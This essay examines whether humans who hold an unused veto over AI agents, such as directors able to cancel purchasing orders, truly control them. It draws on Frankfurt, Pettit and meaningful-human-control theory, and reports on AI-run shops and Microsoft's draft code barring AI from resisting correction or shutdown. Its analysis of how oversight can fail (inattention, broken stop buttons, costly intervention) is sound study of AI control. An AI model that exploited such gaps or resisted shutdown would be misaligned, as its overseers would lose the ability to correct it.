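# Dormant veto power and counterfactual control over AI-run organizations

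## The question, and an example of a veto nobody has used

A veto is dormant when its holder has a standing power to stop or reverse decisions but has not used it for a long time. Constitutions and company charters contain many such powers. They have become a practical concern for AI because some organizations now let AI systems make the day-to-day decisions while a few people keep the right to overrule them. If those people never overrule anything, it is unclear whether they run the organization or merely watch it. Much of the disagreement is about counterfactual control, which is the control a person has because of what they would do, and bring about, if things went differently.

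Suppose a company has handed its purchasing to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. The agents choose suppliers, agree prices and place 10,000 orders a month. Three directors can see every order and cancel any of them within 24 hours by pressing a button. They have cancelled none in two years. Do the directors control purchasing?

A lawyer reading the company's rules would probably say yes, since the directors had the right to stop every purchase the agents made. Someone who sat in the office for those two years would probably say no, since the agents placed 240,000 orders and the directors changed none of them. Both describe the company accurately, but neither knows what the directors would have done about a bad order, which the example has not yet specified.

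### Four versions of the company

Suppose the agents order a year's supply of packaging, paid in advance, from a firm that is plainly about to go bankrupt. What happens next depends on facts that are not in the purchasing record.

- In the *attentive* version, the directors review the orders, can recognise a bad one and would cancel it. They find the packaging order before lunch and cancel it.
- In the *inattentive* version, the button works but nobody looks. The order goes through and the directors hear about it when the packaging fails to arrive.
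- In the *disconnected* version, the directors look, see the problem and press the button. Unknown to them, the button fails, and the order goes through anyway.
- In the *costly* version, the button works, but a cancellation suspends the agents until somebody takes over the purchasing by hand, and no staff remain who could do it. Stopping the order would halt the business.

Until that morning the four companies have identical books. The attentive and the disconnected directors spend their days reading the same screens and reaching the same judgements, and the only difference between them is a piece of wiring that neither group has tried. The costly version is the hardest to classify. Its directors have a veto over disasters and little else, because they might well accept a halt to avoid ruin but would let a merely wasteful order pass.

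Paying attention also takes a lot of time. Ten thousand orders a month is about 330 a day, or 110 for each director, and at a minute per order that comes to nearly two hours daily, weekends included. If one order in 10,000 deserved cancelling, attentive directors would have seen about 24 of them in two years. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, if the directors catch and cancel every bad order, 240,000 orders without a cancellation suggests that bad orders are rarer than about one in 80,000. That is possible, but an outsider who knew only the record should suspect that nobody is looking, or that the directors see bad orders but have too much to lose by cancelling them.

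Companies have a reason to end up in this position. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that intervening in an agent's individual actions defeats the autonomy people deployed it for, while intervening in overall patterns is too coarse, because some harms can be recognized only afterwards. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages and appointments an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved each item, she would lose the time she had hoped to save. They recommend shifting effort to setting rules beforehand, including when the agent must hand a decision to a person, and to inspection afterwards.

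The purchasing directors could take this advice and ask the agents to send up only the unusual orders. Staying attentive would then take minutes a day, but the directors' oversight would be only as good as the agents' sorting.

### Control, responsibility and adequacy

Whether the directors control purchasing is a separate question from whether they are responsible for its results, or whether their control is good enough. Public debate tends to merge these questions. The campaign group Article 36, writing about autonomous weapons, held that humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" decisions about lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from that principle, but several of its cases show that moral responsibility doesn't follow from control as directly as "thus" implies.

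One example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Another is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot ought to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he may have to do. If he skips the check and later finds himself locked in, he can be responsible for the accident because of that omission. If he did everything he should have, the engineers or inspectors he relied on may be responsible instead.

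The directors whose button was disconnected are in much the same position as the pilot. They did not control the packaging order, since pressing the button would have changed nothing. But a person can be to blame for an outcome they did not control, and whether the directors are depends on things such as whether anyone tested the button in two years and whether they had good grounds to trust the people who installed it.

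Whether a system performs adequately is also a separate question from whether anyone controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because it suits her purpose. The weapon does what she wants, and on their account it is under meaningful human control, although the attack is a crime. The reverse can happen in purchasing, where orders can be excellent for two years without anyone having been in control of them.

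How much control is enough also depends on the stakes. According to the same paper, a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop. Three directors who skim the orders for stationery may have enough control over them. If they skimmed a hospital's drug orders the same way, they would still have some control, but too little.

### Tracking and tracing

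Much of the philosophical debate about human control of AI starts from two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed as necessary. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. They take this idea from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge and use it to restate a condition from a theory of moral responsibility. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. They cite an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by checking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. *Tracing* requires that the system's outcomes lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in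 a position to understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

Neither condition refers to a veto. The purchasing agents could satisfy tracking even in the disconnected company, if they buy what the directors' policies call for and would buy differently if the policies changed. The reasons need not be the directors' own, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track those of designers, legislators or others along the chain. They also deny that control requires a person to act close in time or place to the outcome. Somebody who thinks the directors are in control could therefore point to the agents' fidelity to the company's reasons or to the directors' readiness to step in when that fidelity fails. These are quite different, and the inattentive company may have the first but certainly lacks the second.

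The tracing condition is harder for the directors to meet. After two years without looking, the inattentive ones may have little idea what the agents can now do, and the disconnected ones are wrong about the most important safeguard in the system. It is possible for nobody to meet the condition. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military cases, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same case describes an ordinary corporate purchase if a software vendor replaces the programmers and a board replaces the commanders.

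### AI-run businesses in 2026

The purchasing company is invented, but similar businesses exist. The best documented belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of it. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the AI manager's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day about inventory orders, pricing, vendors and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. When its tools break or it is unsure about strategy, the agent consults what the post calls "the Board".

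This is close to the purchasing example, though on a far smaller scale, and the evidence for it is thin. The post is the AI manager's account of its own independence, published in reply to people who suspected a stunt. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. One sceptic had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI decisions. Such logs would show who made each decision, but not what the people at Andon Labs would have done about an order they disliked, which is how the attentive company differs from the inattentive one.

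AI agents do place orders that somebody ought to dislike. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week of stocking, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame", so at least some of these orders were delivered. One café's first week is weak evidence about the error rate of purchasing agents in general, but it suggests that a company would have to demonstrate a rate below one in 80,000 rather than assume it.

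People at Andon Labs have used some of their powers. In August 2026 the San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) presented this as the first time an AI had fired a human, and as Luna's decision. But Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reported that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had also lost track of the policy it had written and needed to be reminded of it.

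Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Yet Fortune (2026) also reported that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, and that the company promised in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." Whether the reviewers controlled the dismissal depends on whether they would have refused if the recommendation had been bad, which no account of the event can show by itself.

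Larger companies describe human control as the power to stop a system. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) summarises the code's aim as ensuring that humans "retain meaningful control". According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and Microsoft intends to train its models on it after a period of public comment. This requirement applies to the AI, which could meet it perfectly even if nobody ever intervened.

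A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, placed the demand on the surrounding organization. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) compares containment to an emergency brake and writes that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". He also wants controls outside the model, tamper-proof records that people can read, and continuous testing of the whole system, including its failures. He holds that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf.

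That testing should reveal that the disconnected company's cancel button doesn't work, so the company would fail Nadella's standard. The inattentive company could meet most of the standard, because its button works and it could keep excellent records of all 240,000 orders even if no director opened them. The costly company's directors can also stop their agents, but only by stopping the business.

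## The case that an unused power to intervene is a form of control

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument that people can control something without acting on it in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He imagined a driver coasting downhill in a car moved by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car's movement because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013). If Frankfurt is right, directors who cancelled nothing in two years may have been in control of purchasing the whole time.

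Frankfurt wanted to know, more generally, what separates an action from a movement that merely happens to somebody. The usual answer is that a movement is an action when the right beliefs and desires cause it. A standard difficulty is the case of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose, because he had lost control of his hand. Frankfurt instead asked whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens.

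Guidance of this kind need not involve any activity. Di Nucci calls it a passive form of control and argues that some control has to be passive. If controlling something always meant doing something, explaining action in terms of control would be circular.

The guidance must be the person's own, though. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Logan Carter, 2023) recounts Frankfurt's example of pupils, which widen when the light fades. This adjustment has a purpose, but people do not guide it. In the purchasing company, agents that reliably fix their own mistakes are like the pupil. The directors guide purchasing in Frankfurt's sense only if they would step in if the agents failed to correct themselves.

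### The editor who changes nothing

The driver is an imperfect model for the directors, because gravity has no purposes and makes no decisions. The political philosopher Philip Pettit offered a closer model in 2006, when he distinguished active control from "virtual" control, which is easier to call standby control. Someone with standby control lets another agent act but would correct the result if it were unsatisfactory. For example, an editor exercises standby control by reading an article, finding nothing to change and printing it. Pettit holds that the editor is as responsible for the article as the author, even though the author wrote every word.

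Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, writes that citizens can control their government "on an active or standby basis", and gives a citizenry ready to protest as an example of standby control. He treats this as separate from whether people act directly or through bodies such as inspectorates. So directors who hired an auditor to read the orders, and gave the auditor authority to cancel them, could have standby control even if they never opened a file themselves.

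In earlier work, Pettit used the same idea to explain why social customs survive. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) describes Pettit's comparison with a ball that rolls in a straight line between side posts. The posts don't push the ball, but they would keep it on course if something knocked it sideways. In Pettit's theory, habit and a shared sense of what is fitting explain why a custom persists from day to day. Self-interest is normally inactive, but it explains why the custom is resilient when following it becomes burdensome.

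This is a good answer to the complaint that the directors contributed nothing to 240,000 orders. The agents' competence explains why the orders were good, but the directors were paying attention and would have overturned bad ones.

Hindriks doubts that Pettit's standby causes were only standing by. In one of Pettit's examples, habit and moral conviction ordinarily sustained slavery, with self-interest in reserve. But slave owners bought slaves on a market for cheap labour, so self-interest seems to have been active throughout. A company could similarly mistake its directors' active control for standby control. If they rewrite the purchasing policy every month, they are actively controlling purchasing, even if they rarely press the cancel button.

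### The argument and its conditions

Put together, the driver and the editor support an argument that runs as follows.

1. A person controls a process if its course depends on whether that person finds it acceptable: it continues while they do, and they would correct it if they did not.
2. This dependence can hold throughout a period in which the person finds everything acceptable and so corrects nothing. (The driver is an example.)
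3. It can also hold when the process is the work of another agent with its own purposes. (The editor is an example.)
4. Some people who hold an unused veto over an organization's decisions stand in this relation to those decisions.
5. So some people control an organization's decisions through a veto they never use.

The conclusion applies to some holders of a veto, and its significance depends on which ones. Premise 1 is the most controversial, since some philosophers think only what actually happens can matter. Premise 4 is the only one a company could check.

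Frankfurt asked only that the driver be prepared and able to intervene effectively. But there are several ways of being unprepared. A driver may have his eyes shut, or see a bend without realising that it is too sharp, or realise it and not care. For a veto this suggests four conditions:

- The holder can *notice* a bad decision while there is still time to stop it.
- The holder can *judge* that it is bad.
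- The holder is *disposed to act* on that judgement.
- The attempt *would succeed*.

These conditions form a chain, so modest weaknesses compound. Let *r* be the probability that the directors stop an order, given that it is a bad one. If they cancel only what they have judged to be bad, then

*r* = P(notice) × P(judge it bad, having noticed) × P(try to cancel, having judged) × P(succeed, having tried).

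If each of the four probabilities is 90%, *r* is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About a third of the bad orders then go through, even though directors could reasonably feel that they were doing well at every stage. If any one of the probabilities is zero, so is *r*.

### The four companies

The order from the failing packaging firm comes out differently in the four companies.

| Company | Notice? | Judge? | Disposed to act? | Would succeed? | Control over the packaging order? |
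|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inattentive | No | Probably, if they looked | Yes, if they knew | Yes | No |
| Disconnected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Costly | Yes | Yes | Only to avoid a loss larger than the cost of a halt | Yes, by halting the business | Probably not |

The inattentive directors do not control the order, because if it were bad, nobody would notice. They can truthfully say that they would have cancelled it if they had known about it, but a driver asleep at the wheel would also steer if he were awake, and he does not control the car.

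The directors would not have to read everything to fix this. In Pettit's theory of customs, people pay no attention to their own interests most of the time. They start to deliberate when the customary behaviour goes too far against those interests, which sets off what Pettit calls the "alarm bells of self-interest". A reliable alarm can therefore replace constant attention. If the company's bank automatically warned the directors about payments to failing suppliers, they might have standby control over that kind of mistake while remaining unaware of others. A warning from the purchasing agents would be less useful, since the agents are what the directors are checking.

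Carter reports a counterexample to Frankfurt, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, that resembles the disconnected company. The driver, whom Mele calls Al, is content to coast, but a mind-reading demon would paralyse him if he changed his mind or tried to intervene. Mele concludes that Al is coasting purposively although he is in no position to intervene, so Frankfurt's condition can't be what makes the coasting purposive.

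Carter replies by rejecting cases of this type altogether, which, as he notes, Frankfurt himself could not do. A less sweeping reply is enough here. Even if Mele is right that Al coasts on purpose, it doesn't follow that Al controls where the car goes. If a child ran into the road, the car would hit the child whatever Al decided. Similarly, the disconnected directors let an order stand deliberately and for reasons, but whether the order goes through does not depend on them.

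In the company whose directors would have to close the business to stop a purchase, the difficulty is whether they are disposed to act. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, says that an agent can interfere at will only if neither interfering nor refraining carries significant costs. Officials who would risk their positions by refusing to impose a law do not impose it voluntarily, and he compares them to judges who say they have no choice about a sentence. Pettit is explaining when officials dominate citizens, but his point also applies to these directors.

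This requirement can't be strict, though, since almost every intervention costs something. It seems better to ask how bad an order would have to be before the directors acted. If a halt costs $500,000 and the packaging order would lose $80,000, sensible directors let the order through. They control only the decisions that would lose more than $500,000, and the agents control the rest. If the company hired two people who could take over the purchasing by hand, the cost of a halt might fall to $20,000. The packaging order would then be within the directors' control, even though the button and the rules about who may press it hadn't changed.

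### Having a power and using it

Anyone who thinks that directors who cancelled nothing controlled nothing is equating a power with its exercise. The philosopher Anthony Kenny thought this sort of reasoning had a long history, and Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes his description of two ways in which philosophers have tried to reduce powers to something else. Hume reduced a power to its exercise when he called the distinction between them frivolous. Descartes reduced powers to their vehicles, meaning whatever a power works through, when he identified all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. The political theorist Peter Morriss took up both points in his own study of power, and the mistakes are now called the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy.

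Lukes accuses a generation of American political scientists, including Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby, of the exercise fallacy. They equated power with success in decision-making, so they studied it by looking for conflicts and seeing who won. A researcher who used this method on the purchasing company would find no conflicts and would have to conclude that the directors had shown no power, even in the attentive version. But power is an ability, and, as Kenny observed, a rational person may choose not to use an ability despite having every opportunity to do so.

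The vehicle fallacy is to mistake the means of power for power itself. Lukes's example is the United States in Vietnam, whose military superiority did not give it the power to win. A cancel button and a clause in the company's rules are also means. The office worker who saw no cancellations and concluded that the directors were not in control committed the exercise fallacy, while the lawyer who found their control in the rulebook came close to the vehicle fallacy.

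A long run of acceptable results is also poor evidence that a veto would succeed. Menge (2017), in *The role of power in social explanation*, points out that employees may regularly do what their boss tells them for reasons of their own, which doesn't show that she could make them do it. She also doesn't have power over them if they will work late only when they are feeling generous. Similarly, if the purchasing agents obeyed cancellations only when they agreed with them, the directors would only be able to suggest cancellations.

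Menge also stresses how much a boss depends on other people. Firing someone works because the payroll office stops the salary and the security staff stop opening the door. Similarly, cancelling an order requires a bank that will hold the payment and a supplier that will accept the cancellation, and testing only the button would not show whether they will do so.

Using a power doesn't guarantee control either. Pettit distinguishes control from mere influence. A person controls an outcome only if their influence makes the outcome they want more likely. An essay on his work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of a man who stands in the middle of the road waving his arms. He will distract the drivers and change how they behave, but he can't direct them unless they recognise his signals.

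Suppose the directors cancelled one order in a hundred at random. They would cancel about 100 a month, which would look far more impressive than cancelling none. But they would stop only 1% of the bad orders, the same percentage as for good orders. Control requires *r* to be well above the rate at which the directors cancel good orders.

Lukes repeats Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. This suggests a practical test. Suppose the bankrupt packaging firm is run by crooks who know everything about it. They would bribe the attentive directors to look away, but not the inattentive directors, who already aren't watching, or the disconnected ones, who can't stop the order. In the costly company, they would bribe the directors only if they planned a fraud big enough to justify a shutdown.

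### A power that nobody expects to see used

The question of how much control directors have when a cancellation is very unlikely resembles a dispute about freedom in political philosophy. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner hold that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Ian Carter (not the Carter who wrote about the coasting driver) and Matthew Kramer argue that a power to interfere reduces other people's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue his whole community but wants only to live alone in the hills. He thinks the neighbours lose almost no freedom if there is almost no chance that the giant will come down. Pettit and Skinner answer that probability is the wrong measure, because a slave who charms his master into leniency makes interference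 less likely but is still subject to the master's power.

A precise definition of "likely" resolves much of the disagreement about the veto. The chance that the directors will cancel the next order is different from the chance that they would cancel it if it were bad. The overall rate of cancellations is roughly *p* × *r*, where *p* is the share of orders that are bad and *r*, as before, is the probability of stopping a bad one. The rate can be low because few orders are bad or because the directors are unlikely to stop a bad one.

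Suppose that one in a million orders at one company is bad, and the directors stop 90% of the bad ones. At a second company, one in 10,000 is bad, and the directors stop 0.9% of them. Both sets of directors cancel about 0.9 orders per million, and both have roughly an 80% chance of cancelling none of the 240,000 orders placed over two years. But in that time, the second company's directors should expect to let through nearly 24 bad orders, while the first company's should expect to let through 0.024, or about one every 80 years. Directors who are unlikely to use their veto can therefore still have excellent control, if the reason is that the agents rarely place bad orders.

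Pettit and Skinner's argument does little to show that people who could intervene but would not are in control. It may show that the kindly master has power over the slave, but a master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did, is not directing the slave's conduct. Likewise, directors who had privately resolved never to cancel anything would keep their power over the agents but would not control what the company buys.

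Mele also describes a driver like this. In a second version of the story, which Carter also reports, Al is reckless and has decided to keep coasting no matter what. Mele concludes that the coasting is purposive although Al isn't prepared to intervene. Carter answers that "prepared" should mean only that Al is able to intervene. In Carter's continuation of the story, Al is heading for a cliff when he sees his family standing across the road to stop him, and he brakes.

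Carter's definition seems too broad, since it would put directors in control merely because they had a working button. The story of Al, who was wrong about what he would do, is more useful. Directors may also be wrong about themselves, in either direction. Some who have resolved never to interfere would cancel an order that threatened to ruin the company, and others who think of themselves as vigilant would find a reason to let it pass. Whether directors have control depends on how they would respond to the kind of bad order in question, and their stated intentions are only modest evidence of that.

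### Setting up a process and controlling it

The inattentive directors might also argue that they exercised control by choosing these agents and writing the purchasing policy in the expectation of getting the results they wanted.

Pettit has made a comparable claim about assemblies of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. The public does not instruct such an assembly and can't vote it out, but he thinks the public still has a form of control over its decisions, since the assembly exists because its members can be expected to decide as the public would. A critic can reply that the public controlled only the choice of procedure and has no influence on what the members decide once they are sitting. The likeness between the assembly and the public also doesn't seem to matter. A perverse public could appoint people it expected to decide against its wishes, and it would have just as much control over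 the result as long as those people were predictable.

This criticism looks correct, but it does not undermine standby control, because standby control is a power that continues after the process has started. Pettit seems to accept that a continuing power is necessary in some cases. In his 2019 chapter, he says that people governed by "robotic rule" must be able to reconsider whether to keep it, since otherwise later generations would live under the will of whoever introduced it. He also imagines a committee that always chooses policies that everyone can accept, and says that it still dominates the citizens because nothing forces it to choose those policies. Purchasing agents that no one could correct would be in the same position as the committee, even if they happened to buy exactly what the directors wanted.

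Arrangements made in advance can preserve some control if people can revoke them. In another of Pettit's examples, a person who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday, he is applying her terms. She has given up control over that weekend but not over later ones, because she can have the passport back the following Friday if she asks.

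Directors would be in a similar position if they never looked at an order but studied the accounts every January and were ready to replace the agents over poor figures. They would have standby control over how the company buys from year to year, but not over the packaging order, which would be paid for and lost long before January.

### Two controllers of one order

If the attentive directors and the agent that placed the packaging order both control it, the order has two controllers. Di Nucci accepts a similar result in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. He mainly argues that the coasting driver example conflicts with a thought experiment Frankfurt published in 1969, in which a man called Black is ready to make Jones do something that Jones then does unprompted. In a footnote, Di Nucci adds that if guidance is what makes something a person's action, Black seems to be acting along with Jones even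 while only waiting.

It is hard to believe that the directors controlled every purchase just because they could have intervened. That would mean they had bought 240,000 things, most of which they could not name. By the same reasoning, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal would be driving in every lesson, even when the pupil needed no help.

The solution is to keep Frankfurt's point about control and drop the idea that whoever has control also performs the action. Frankfurt's driver was the only agent involved, so it was natural to credit him with both. An editor who changes nothing has control over what appears in print but has not written the article. Two parties can have control at once, just as two motives can produce one piece of behaviour. Hindriks criticises Pettit's theory of customs for assuming that either rules or self-interest must explain what people do on a given occasion,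 when the evidence suggests that both often influence behaviour together.

The directors and the agents also control different things. The agents choose which of perhaps 50 acceptable packaging firms gets the business, while the directors decide whether an unacceptable one can keep it. In this respect a veto is like the posts beside Pettit's rolling ball, which limit how far it can stray but don't affect where it runs between them. Even the attentive directors, who meet all four conditions, have less control than an editor, who can rewrite a sentence. If the directors preferred one of the 50 firms, they could only keep cancelling orders until the agents happened to choose it.

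## Frankfurt-style cases with the human as the standby intervener

Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides a car without touching the controls, supports the directors' claim to be in control of purchasing. But a story Frankfurt published nine years earlier seems to count against them. In it, a schemer named Black also stands ready to intervene and never has to, and he appears to have no responsibility for what happens.

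### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) set out to refute the principle of alternate possibilities, which states that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He observed that practically nobody questioned it. The principle seems to explain why people who act under hypnosis or from an irresistible compulsion have an excuse. But hypnosis both makes the person act and makes it impossible for them not to. Frankfurt wanted an example in which something removes the alternatives without producing the action.

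Frankfurt began with cases in which Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he stays calm and acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have moved him if he had decided differently. A critic can object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt introduced Black to answer this objection.

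1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but he prefers not to show his hand unless he must.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black can tell which way Jones will go, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other.
3. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will make sure that he decides to do, and does, what Black wants. He might use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain.
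4. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it. Black never intervenes.

In many retellings, Jones kills a man named Smith. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt's explanation is that "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence". He proposed a replacement principle, under which a person is not responsible for an action if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. He also noted that a machine, or even natural forces with no purpose, could do Black's job.

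In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman argues that Frankfurt supplied a recipe for counterexamples, not just one. The recipe starts with any case in which the lack of an alternative seems to excuse someone. For example, Ann steals a bag because her kleptomania makes her. The recipe then changes the story so that Ann decides to steal the bag for her own reasons, and her kleptomania would have taken over only if she had decided against it. She has no more of an alternative than before, but she no longer has an excuse.

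### The directors in Black's place

In the purchasing company, the AI agents play Jones and the directors play Black. The agents order packaging from a sound supplier. The directors read the order, find nothing wrong and leave it alone, but they would have cancelled it if the supplier had been about to fail.

Only the attentive directors resemble Black. He watches closely and is an excellent judge of what he sees, while the inattentive directors do not watch closely. He is also willing to go to considerable lengths to get his way, which the directors in the costly company are not. If Black's equipment had been broken, as the disconnected directors' button is, Jones would have had an alternative.

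For the attentive directors, the comparison yields what might be called the parity argument:

1. Black's idle readiness leaves Jones fully responsible for what Jones does.
2. It gives Black no responsibility for what Jones does.
3. The directors stand to the agents as Black stands to Jones.
4. So the directors' idle readiness gives them no responsibility for the agents' orders.

Frankfurt argued only for the first premise. He wanted to know whether Jones was responsible, and said little about Black except that his sinister intent never came into play. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023), which defines responsibility partly in terms of what caused the outcome, gives some support to the second premise. Beckers criticises a rival theory for implying that Black and Jones both caused Smith's death, which he calls "not a sensible result". He points out that causes are usually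 events or omissions, and a plan to act under certain conditions is neither.

Even if the argument works, it is about responsibility. It shows that the directors lack control only if whoever controls an outcome is responsible for it. Frankfurt's story does not support that premise, because Black has a great deal of control. Black will get his way whatever Jones is inclined to do, and Frankfurt accepts that what Jones does is not up to Jones. Black would notice a wrong choice, recognise it as wrong, act and succeed. If *r* measures how reliably he would correct Jones, as it measured how reliably the directors would stop a bad order, then Black's *r* is 1.

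In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), the philosopher John Martin Fischer treated Frankfurt's examples as separating responsibility from control. Jones is responsible but lacks the power to make things go otherwise. Black seems to have that power, though according to the parity argument he is not responsible. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still say that the directors control purchasing.

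### Guaranteeing an outcome and blocking one

Black would have brought about the same result that Jones brought about alone, whereas a cancellation would bring about the opposite result. A causal model, which lists what each event depends on, makes the difference plain. Beckers models a version in which Jones poisons Smith, but Black would otherwise have given Jones a gun and made him shoot:

- Smith dies if Jones poisons him or shoots him.
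- Jones shoots if Black manipulates him.
- Black manipulates Jones if Jones does not use the poison.

Jones used the poison, so Black did nothing. If Black had manipulated him anyway, Smith would still have died. In this model, then, Black's inaction made no difference to the death. The attentive company needs a different model:

- An order goes through if the agents place it and the directors do not cancel it.
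- The directors cancel an order if it is bad.

The agents placed a good order, so the directors did nothing. But if the directors had cancelled it anyway, it would not have gone through. All 240,000 orders depended on the directors' inaction in this way. Under two of the definitions of causation that Beckers compares, including the one he favours, such dependence is enough to make something a cause. So the directors' failure to cancel was a cause of every purchase, while Black's failure to intervene was not a cause of Smith's death.

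However, this kind of causation extends to many other people. The orders also depended on the bank's staff, who could have frozen the payments, and on every hacker who could have broken into the purchasing system but didn't. The directors are surely more involved than the hackers, but the causal model doesn't explain why.

A veto also leaves the agents far more freedom than Black leaves Jones, since they can choose any acceptable supplier. So their choice hardly raises Frankfurt's question about Jones, which is whether someone with no alternative can be responsible.

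Another difference between Black and a board is agency. *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* objects that the classic examples rely on an intervener who is supposed to be an agent but has no agency. Black does what the story requires, so a machine could replace him. Directors could see a bad order and let it through. This makes them less reliable than Black, but it also makes leaving an order alone a decision that others can ask them to defend.

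### An AI agent that may not be responsible

Jones acts for his own reasons, so he can be held responsible while Black looks on. The purchasing agents, however, may not be capable of responsibility. Many people regard free will as a precondition for responsibility, and List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that free will in AI is less far-fetched than it sounds. His three tests are whether the system is an intentional agent, whether it has alternative possibilities, and whether it has causal control over its actions.

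The test of alternative possibilities seems hard for an agent under close supervision to pass. Kaiserman discusses List's earlier interpretation of the test, on which people could have acted otherwise if doing so was compatible with their exact psychological state beforehand. Jones passes because his state of mind doesn't determine whether Black will step in. By the same reasoning, supervision need not deprive the purchasing agents of alternatives. But Kaiserman objects that this makes the test too easy, since Ann would pass even when her kleptomania made her steal, because her state of mind doesn't rule out somebody curing her just in time.

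If the agents aren't responsible for the orders, one option is to hold the directors responsible so that somebody is. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines a person as responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Attentive directors had such a strategy for every order, so under this definition somebody would be responsible for every order.

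This definition is a version of the principle of alternate possibilities, which the paper calls Frankfurt's principle, although Frankfurt stated it only to reject it. Filling the gap this way has a serious drawback. It would clear Jones of responsibility for Smith's death, since nothing Jones could have done would have saved Smith.

There is also less need to fill the responsibility gap if responsibility is not a fixed quantity. Baum and colleagues reject the "pie model", in which one person's share leaves less for the others. If the person who deployed an AI agent and the company that supplied it are both answerable for a harm, each is answerable for all of it. It seems to follow that Jones's responsibility doesn't reduce Black's, and that the agents' lack of responsibility doesn't increase the directors'. Someone who watches an avalanche bury an empty hut does not become responsible for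 the damage just because the avalanche can't be.

### Strangers and directors

Unlike the hackers, the directors put the agents to work and have the job of overseeing them. Baum and colleagues argue that some duties come with a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions or a surgeon's duty to guard against harming patients, whether or not a contract requires it. They argue that someone who deploys an AI agent has a similar duty and remains answerable for harm within the scope of that duty, even when not at fault.

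Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people entitled to one, which doesn't automatically mean deserving blame. In their example, an AI secretary working for the head of a research group might decline so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor. The student can demand an explanation from the head, who may be able to show that the AI's instructions were reasonable, or that she could not have been expected to see the problem.

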